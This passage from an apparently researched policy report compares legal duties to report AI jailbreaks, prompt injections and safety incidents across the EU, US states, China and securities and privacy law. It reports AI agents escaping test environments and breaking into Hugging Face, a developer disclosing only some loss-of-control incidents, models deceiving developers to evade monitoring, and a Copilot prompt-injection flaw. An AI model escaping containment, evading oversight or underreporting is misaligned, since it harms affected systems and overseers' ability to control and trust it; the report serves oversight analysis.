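The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By the final report, it must also explain the root cause, including the inputs used and any "circumventions" of its safeguards, so if a jailbreak contributed to the incident, the AI Office should learn how it worked.

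In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that follows the same list. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Under the Code, companies should also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers where to report them.

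The AI Office must keep the reports confidential. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't follow the Code, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, must still meet the duty in Article 55 and show that it complies by other adequate means.

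### California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

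- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

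Deception by the model is the only category of incident that is reportable before anyone has come to harm. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't fit it, because it involves a person tricking the model rather than the model deceiving its developer.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information already public in a similar form.

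The condition about human oversight leaves a gap in what developers must report. Suppose criminals use a jailbroken model to wreck the computers of several banks, causing $2 billion in damage. The developer would have to report the attack if the model ran it alone, but might not have to if a criminal directed every step. A prosecutor could argue that a jailbroken model has "evaded" its developer's control, but the developer could reply that it was the user who evaded that control.

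If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline doesn't make any other kind of event reportable.

The 15-day report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain how a jailbreak worked. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised totals each year.

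Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report an incident, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps.

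New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to delay the deadline by prolonging an internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the required contents of the report are the same as California's.

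Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from public records requests, but the office must consider passing them to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements through its own rules. New York might therefore be able to require reports of serious jailbreaks without new legislation, although developers would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the law's definitions.

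### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn the user or restrict or end the service, keep records, and report the activity to the authorities.

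Both duties apply even if no one was harmed. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to produce illegal instructions for a weapon, the provider must report the content even if only a researcher saw it. The rule also has no severity threshold, so on a literal reading it covers many minor cases.

Article 14 isn't a good model for reporting jailbreaks in other countries, despite its broader trigger. Illegal content in China includes political speech that other countries protect, so providers could have to report a jailbreak that produced criticism of the government as well as one that produced a recipe for a nerve agent. Article 14 also requires a report about the content or the user, but doesn't specifically require an account of the weakness that let the user past the safeguards.

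The measures don't set a number of days for making the report or list what it must contain. Officials who carry out inspections must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Penalties mostly come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

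### Companies listed on US stock exchanges

To protect investors, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026).

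This disclosure is public, unlike the reports to AI regulators. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The SEC can bring an enforcement case against a company that fails to disclose.

The rule covers Google's parent company, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but not privately owned developers. It also applies to unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or the data on them. When someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to attack a hospital chain, the developer's systems may be working normally. A listed hospital chain may have to disclose the attack, but the developer usually would not.

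### Four cases

The table shows how each set of rules applies to four events, assuming that the developer is subject to those rules and knows what happened. Finding out what happened is often the hardest part.

| Rules | A researcher shows a universal jailbreak and no harm follows | Criminals use a jailbroken model to steal data | A jailbreak contributes to one death | A jailbreak helps cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
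|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | No incident report, but the developer may have to update its file with the AI Office | Yes, within 5 days under the Code if the breach is serious | Yes, within 10 days | Yes, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| California | No | No, unless it meets the catastrophic-risk test | Probably not, unless the jailbreak counts as "loss of control" | Yes, within 15 days, if the model gave expert-level weapons help or acted without human oversight; otherwise doubtful |
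| New York, from January 2027 | No | Same as California | Same as California | Same test as California, within 72 hours |
| China | Yes, if the model produced illegal content | Yes | Yes, if the content or the use was illegal | Yes, if the content or the use was illegal |
| US listed-company rule | No | The victim, if it is listed and the theft is material; usually not the developer | No | A listed victim of a material cyberattack; usually not the developer |

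The EU and the two states differ most when a jailbreak leads to a single death. Suppose a man uses a jailbroken chatbot to work out how to poison a relative, the relative dies, and the police tell the developer. In the EU, the developer would have ten days to report the death. In California, one death is below the 50-person threshold, so the developer would have to report it only if "loss of control" includes a user getting past the safeguards. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, which more naturally describes a model acting on its own.

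The universal jailbreak found by an honest researcher is arguably the most useful of the four for a regulator to hear about, because the developer can still prevent the harm. Neither the EU nor either state requires an incident report about it. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, which goes further than either state law.

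### Other ways a harmless jailbreak can reach a regulator

Europe's Code requires reporting less directly, through updates to a document called the Model Report. A company writes this report for the AI Office before it puts a covered model on the market, and explains in it why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The European Commission's examples of such grounds include a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

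Suppose a developer told the AI Office that its model's biological risks were acceptable because the safety classifiers stopped nearly all dangerous requests. If a researcher then found a method that defeated the classifiers every time, the justification would no longer hold, and the developer would have to reassess the risk and update the report.

This update is much slower than an incident report. Under the Code, the company should complete it within "a reasonable amount of time", and has five more business days to share it after approving it. A developer could also fix the jailbreak quickly and decide that the justification still holds. Under the Code, companies should also include patterns such as data on near misses in their serious incident reports, but a company that has had no serious incident doesn't write one.

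SB 53 also protects a developer's employees who are responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This applies even if no harm has happened yet. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous jailbreak that the company has no duty to report.

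Researchers outside the company have less help. Like any member of the public, they can use the reporting systems in both states, but those systems are for critical safety incidents, and officials don't have to review reports from the public.

### What New York's original bill would have covered

New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. The term covered actual critical harm and several events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the critical failure of any technical control and the unauthorised use of a model.

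A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably have met that test. The safeguards are a technical control, and a method that defeats them across a wide range of requests looks like a critical failure. The model's answers would be evidence of the increased risk. If the researcher had the developer's permission to test the model, the use would have been authorised, but the failure of the control would still have counted.

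It is less certain that a cyber jailbreak would have had to be reported. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention to commit what would be a serious crime. A jailbreak that helped a human hacker might not increase the risk of critical harm under that definition. Developers would not have had to report minor jailbreaks, which is sensible given how many there are.

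The bill would still have left room for argument, because it didn't define "critical failure". In a case like Fable 5, Anthropic could have argued that a technique for finding flaws gave no evidence of increased risk if weaker models could find the same flaws. But the company would have had to decide this within 72 hours of learning the facts, and a wrong decision could have led to a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

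Hochul proposed replacing New York's bill with wording taken almost exactly from California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, including the 72-hour deadline, but the final definition dropped both the failure of controls and unauthorised use, which left a much shorter list of reportable events.

California had already narrowed its own bill, SB 53, in a similar way. According to a State Assembly analysis, amendments limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

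### False statements about catastrophic risk

Developers in California often don't have to disclose a jailbreak, but SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. These bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

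The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Suppose a large developer announces that nobody has found a way to get weapons instructions from its model, while its safety team is working on a universal jailbreak that does so. The company would have trouble claiming good faith if the executives who approved the announcement knew about the jailbreak, but it would have a much better defence if its only notice had been a researcher's email that arrived an hour earlier and that nobody had read.

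Partial truths are harder to judge. A company might write that its safeguards withstood 1,000 hours of expert testing and leave out that they failed in hour 1,001. That statement would be accurate but misleading, and the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The omission would still have to be material, and a narrow jailbreak that revealed nothing dangerous probably wouldn't meet that standard.

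The law doesn't punish silence in itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish less about its safeguards. SB 53 limits this option for large developers, because they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. A developer that knew of a serious unfixed jailbreak at release would have to be careful about how it described the risk, but it could stay silent between releases.

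New York's final law contains the same ban. The version in the original bill was broader in that it expressly covered misleading omissions, but narrower in that it applied only to documents produced under the law and only if the developer acted knowingly.

### Why regulators might want to hear about near misses

The main argument for reporting jailbreaks that have not caused harm is that waiting for harm defeats much of the purpose of reporting when the harm could be enormous, because the report would help investigators but come too late for the victims. Both state legislatures wrote that reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But under their definitions, a developer that knows its model will help design a biological weapon may have nothing to report until the weapon has killed or injured more than 50 people.

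A regulator could also notice patterns that no single company can see. If the same technique works once against each of six companies' models, each company may treat it as an isolated problem. An agency that received all six reports would know the technique was spreading and could warn developers that hadn't yet encountered it.

Near misses also give regulators more to learn from, because disasters are rare. A country might go ten years without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, and a regulator that collected reports only of attacks would learn little in that time. A record of how often testers defeated each company's biological safeguards, and how long repairs took, would show much earlier whether the risk was rising. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a US reporting hub that would cover both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities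 related to weapons.

The Code warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may already be lost, overwritten or scattered. A developer that had reported a jailbreak when it first appeared would have a dated record of what it knew and did.

### Volume, leaks, self-incrimination and overreaction

The most practical objection is that there would be too many reports. A severity threshold would solve much of this, as long as the developer couldn't avoid reporting by underrating the severity of its own jailbreaks. An agency could ask for quick reports of universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, and for totals of the rest.

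A government office that collected these reports would face the same risk of theft as an independent clearinghouse. The risk grows if officials forward the reports to other agencies, as both states allow. But regulators don't need working prompts to decide whether a case is urgent. The "short and plain" description that California requires would be enough for an initial report, and specialists could examine the method on the developer's own systems.

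Self-incrimination is harder to deal with, because a mandatory report would add to the records that developers may already fear will be used against them in a lawsuit. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. New York offers less reassurance, because the office that receives a report must consider sending it to the attorney general, who enforces the law.

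Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the safety rules, generally doesn't use these reports against the people who sent them, except in cases of crimes and accidents. But removing an AI company's name from a report might not hide which company sent it, because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with many thousands of pilots.

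The Fable 5 shutdown gives developers a reason to fear that the government will overreact to a report. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown of its newest model will look for reasons to call a jailbreak insignificant. But the government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak without a mandatory reporting system, so the absence of one does not protect developers from a shutdown. A system that gave the developer a chance to respond before the government acted might have led to a calmer outcome.

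These objections are good reasons to limit what developers report and how officials may use it, but weaker ones for exempting a universal jailbreak for biological weapons from reporting, since such cases are few, the possible harm is very large, and a useful report can omit the method.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous jailbreaks. The closest proposal is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the US House of Representatives. Merken and Scarcella quote Moran calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Its text is dated 23 June, when Fable 5 was still offline.

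Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, based on what the models can do. A covered developer would have seven days to report listed events, or less if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The list includes a model trying to escape human control, attempted theft of weights, and capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

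The bill also covers near misses. A developer would have to report a listed incident or harm that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, if only something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. One of the bill's examples is "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". That describes an honest researcher with a universal jailbreak quite well, because the safeguards have failed and only the researcher's good intentions prevent the harm. The developer could still dispute whether harm was "reasonably likely", especially if nobody else knew the method.

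The report would describe any known safeguard failure and method of attack. It would be exempt from public records laws, and nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or prosecution. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case, but they could act on it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

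These protections address the worry about lawsuits better than the worry about overreaction. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, which ordered the Fable 5 restrictions. The department justified those restrictions on national security grounds, so the bill's exception would probably have let it do the same again.

Senators have also considered a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of those steps. Under such a law, the government might ask a company about its jailbreaks, but the company would not necessarily have to report each serious one.

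Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect. If Congress later creates a federal reporting system, both states can accept compliance with it in place of their own incident rules, provided it is at least roughly as strict.

### Enforcement in Europe and the dispute over testing

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The first major test of those powers concerns that summer's break-ins from test environments, which involved no jailbreak. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, adds that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

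*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The Commission can fine the companies for incomplete or misleading answers even if it never proves that they broke a reporting rule.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers incidents caused by models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model in testing is excluded, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to report what the model does, even if it damages another company's systems.

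Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI was legally required to report its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI went beyond its legal duty by reporting it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

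The wording of the exemption favours developers when a model has never been on the market. Article 55, however, requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Code applies incident reporting to the "entire model lifecycle". But the Code is voluntary and can't create a legal duty that the Act leaves out. The exemption looks weaker when a company tests a version of a model it already sells, because the Code generally treats versions with fewer safeguards as part of the same model.

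This dispute mostly doesn't affect jailbreaks of commercial models, because those models are already on the market. But if a model jailbroken by an outside tester caused serious harm during an evaluation before launch, the developer might argue that it had nothing to report. If the tester found a universal jailbreak but caused no serious harm, there would be no serious incident on either reading. A company that follows the Code would still have to describe the relevant test results and the limits of its safeguards in the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day the model goes on sale.

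## What users and business customers are told

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report to governments, so customers have to rely on older rules to learn about a failed safeguard. Data-protection law gives people a right to know when someone else may have obtained their personal information. Consumer-protection law limits what a company may say, or leave out, about the safety of its products.

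### When an attack counts as a data breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The breach can be accidental, so a software bug counts as well as a break-in.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data (the "controller") must tell the data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It does not have to do so if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too, in plain language and without undue delay. It can make a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. In November 2025 the European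 Commission proposed extending the Article 33 deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.

Many successful prompt injections fit the definition. If one makes a solicitor's email assistant send a client's file to a stranger, that is an unauthorised disclosure. The law firm is the controller, and the company that supplies the assistant is usually a "processor", which handles data on the firm's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and under European regulators' guidance the controller's 72 hours normally start when the processor tells it. The client may therefore have to wait for the supplier to notify the firm, and then for the firm to notify them.

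An ordinary jailbreak for misuse is not a data breach, because no personal data leaves anyone's control when a chatbot writes malware for a criminal. If the malware then steals a hospital's patient records, the hospital must report the breach, but the developer doesn't have to, even if only the developer knows which model wrote the code. A jailbreak would count as a breach at the developer if it got the model to reveal another user's conversations.

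All 50 US states also have breach-notification laws, but Merken and Scarcella point out that the requirements differ and that no comprehensive federal law exists. Most state laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or with bank details that allow access to the account. A leaked conversation about a user's divorce would be personal data under the GDPR, but many states would not require notice of the leak.

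Neither system covers a flaw that nobody has exploited. Breach law does not require a company to disclose a dangerous prompt injection flaw that it fixes before any data leaks.

### Silence, half-truths and false reassurance

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella write that such practices could include concealing known security weaknesses or making claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

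If a company advertises that nobody can extract its assistant's stored files, and its security team knows that someone has, the advertisement is deceptive. Complete silence is harder to judge. In 1984 the FTC ruled on the tractor maker International Harvester, which had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when the driver loosened the fuel cap. The agency held that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. It was unfair because the injuries were severe, farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a proper warning would have cost little.

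A prompt injection that lets strangers read a user's email is quite similar to the tractor, because the user bears the harm and could avoid it by disconnecting the inbox. A misuse jailbreak is a poor match because it usually harms people other than the user. Consumer law therefore gives developers a reason to warn users about prompt injections, but for misuse jailbreaks it mainly punishes false reassurance.

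State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and ten of them sued OpenAI in 2026, starting with Florida's in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's advertisements presented ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy and didn't disclose that it makes mistakes. Four of the suit's ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

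Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks adequately. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

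California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closest to addressing safeguards. It concerns a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but then ignored its own policies. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

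OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical reports since July (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The gap between 80 and 27 could also have an innocent explanation, such as a wider definition of "incident" in the private count. But a company that publishes a list of incidents invites readers to assume the list is complete. If it isn't, the company should say what it left out and why.

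California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe almost nothing if the court counted each misleading blog post as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled Californians.

These cases are mostly about harmful conversations and escaped agents rather than jailbreaks, and the states still have to prove them. The same theory could apply to false reassurance about jailbreaks.

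Reports to regulators could supply proof that a company misled the public. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the case of Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had really happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court let key claims go ahead after comparing the two accounts.

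The Cruise court also treated technical terms more strictly than loose ones. It dismissed complaints about "fully driverless" but allowed those about "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines the levels. "No known universal jailbreak" might become a testable claim in the same way once developers agree on a severity scale. Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, suggest that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements. That may be good legal advice, but vague wording is less useful to a customer comparing two models.

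### What business customers can do with a warning

Businesses that build on a model can often do more with a warning than individual users can. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model in its customer-service chat, and the developer warns it that a new jailbreak makes the model ignore the limits that business customers set. The bank could stop the assistant from making payments but let it keep answering questions about opening hours. It could also search its logs for odd transactions, warn its own customers if it finds any, or move the service to another model.

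The bank may also be the only company that can identify the attacker, because the developer sees requests arriving from the bank's account, while the bank knows which customer was logged in. Warning the bank is therefore useful even for a misuse jailbreak that poses no danger to it.

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers had to find out at short notice where they were using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for indirect connections as well as obvious ones, including automatic fallbacks and outside suppliers that might still be sending requests to the model. It also suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced it. Before switching, a company should check whether its contracts, data-handling rules or industry regulations require it to review the replacement. For example, a hospital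 that has validated one model for summarising patient notes can't safely switch to another without validating that one too.

All of this depends on the customer hearing about the problem. The GDPR requires notice if the customer's personal data has leaked, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise the same in their standard data-processing terms. As of 2025, none of the three promised in its standard terms to tell business customers when somebody got past a model's safeguards.

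Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation up to date. A customer could argue that an unfixed universal jailbreak is one of those limitations. But the Act's list of what the documentation must contain doesn't mention safeguards, and the Act sets no deadline for updating the documentation after a failure.

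Anthropic's June promise to report significant jailbreaks covers the US government but not customers. Telling customers is riskier because a developer may have hundreds of thousands of business customers, and some could be attackers or leak the news before the fix is ready. But a bank whose AI assistant can move money arguably needs the warning sooner than an official does.

A large customer could negotiate its own disclosure clause. For example, the clause might require the developer to notify the customer within two days of confirming a jailbreak above an agreed severity, or any prompt injection that affects a feature the customer uses. The notice would name the affected feature and suggest a temporary setting, and the customer would agree to keep the notice confidential until the problem is fixed. Small customers can't negotiate such terms, so they will get this protection only if developers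 put it in their standard contracts or a law requires it.

### When the fix causes problems

Customers may notice the fix more than they would have noticed the jailbreak, because the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June dispute blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did.

Suppose a software company sends 10,000 requests a day, one of which is malicious, and a new classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. Each day it will block about 200 harmless requests and at most one malicious one. Any given block is therefore probably a mistake, and the company needs to know about the new classifier so that its staff don't spend a week looking for a bug in their own code.

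Fable 5 users see a notice when a blocked request goes to an older model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains why this happens, which blocks don't lead to a switch, and how to manage automatic switching. A help page may not be enough for an automated system. If the system was tested on one model and silently receives answers from another, its results may get worse without its owner knowing why.

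Anthropic originally did not tell users when some of Fable 5's safeguards took effect. After complaints, it apologised and made those safeguards visible, according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved. It also explained how to report a mistaken block, including through an appeal form for businesses that connect to the model through their own software.

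An attacker who sees every block could plausibly keep adjusting a request until it gets through. But if safeguards are hidden, honest customers cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from a weak model or a blocked request. Telling users that a block occurred, without explaining exactly what triggered it, seems a reasonable compromise. Users can then also report mistaken blocks, which helps the developer narrow the filter. Anthropic later retrained a separate biology classifier after taking advice from outside experts, and says the classifier now blocks far fewer harmless questions.

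### Three real notices

Companies have published few customer notices about misuse jailbreaks. The closest comparisons are a data leak, a prompt injection and a break-in by AI agents.

| Notice | What went wrong | Delay | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | A bug showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details | 4 days after the leak | None |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Hidden instructions could have made an office assistant leak company data | About 5 months after the private report | None needed |
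| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents broke into part of its systems | Within days of detection | Replace access tokens and check account activity |

The OpenAI leak happened on 20 March 2023. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and published a fuller account on 24 March, quoted in ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information*. During a nine-hour window, some subscribers might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type and expiry date, and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI said this may have affected 1.2% of paying subscribers active in that window, and that it had contacted those affected.

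Readers could work out from OpenAI's account whether they were likely to have been affected, but it didn't suggest anything they could do. OpenAI wrote that it was confident there was "no ongoing risk to users' data", but a stranger who knew a subscriber's name, email address and the last four digits of their card could have written a convincing fake message from their bank. A one-sentence warning about such messages would have helped.

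Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that a single email could make it disclose internal data without the user clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and both companies made the flaw public that June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number, rated it critical, and said that no customers had been harmed or needed to act.

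No data is known to have leaked, so breach law didn't require a notice. Microsoft's disclosure of the fix was an improvement, because until recently cloud companies often kept quiet about such fixes. Customers still had to take Microsoft's word that nobody had used the flaw. Some would probably have limited what Copilot could read if they had known in February, but an early warning to so many companies would almost certainly have reached attackers too.

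Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, while it was still investigating. The notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it didn't yet know whether the breach had affected customer data, and promised to contact anyone affected. *Hugging Face confirms breach affected internal datasets and credentials* (kamal, 2026) reports that the company urged users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs log in to an account.

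A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July, and the company later corrected its statements about the length of the attack, the datasets and an outside party's role, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intruders turned out to have accessed five customer datasets. Waiting for a complete and correct account would have left users with exposed tokens for at least eleven more days. Replacing a token takes a few minutes and does no harm if it proves unnecessary, so it was worth advising users to do it before anyone knew whether they needed to.

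### The Italian fine

OpenAI told its users about the 2023 leak, but Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. Ten days after the leak, the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over five alleged violations: failing to notify the Garante of the breach, and failings over the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, puts the number of affected Italian users at about 440.

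On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole fine because the Garante no longer had the power to impose it. Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead on a company whose processing affects several EU countries, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European office. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority.

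Having decided that point, the court didn't consider OpenAI's other arguments, including its objection to the charge about the breach. So three years after the leak, the Italian case hadn't settled whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante. The 72-hour limit would also have been hard to apply, because it runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, and OpenAI discovered the payment leak only after investigating the chat titles.

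### Notifying everyone or only those who can act

Many people ignore breach notices or never learn of the breach. Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people the known breaches that had exposed their email addresses, and they hadn't heard of 74% of those breaches. Some may have forgotten a notice, and others may never have received one.

People who know about a breach don't always act on it either. Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Apu Kapadia (2020) studied the real browsing and password data of 249 volunteers, 63 of whom had accounts on websites that announced a breach. Only a third of the 63 changed their password on the affected site, and 13% did so within three months.

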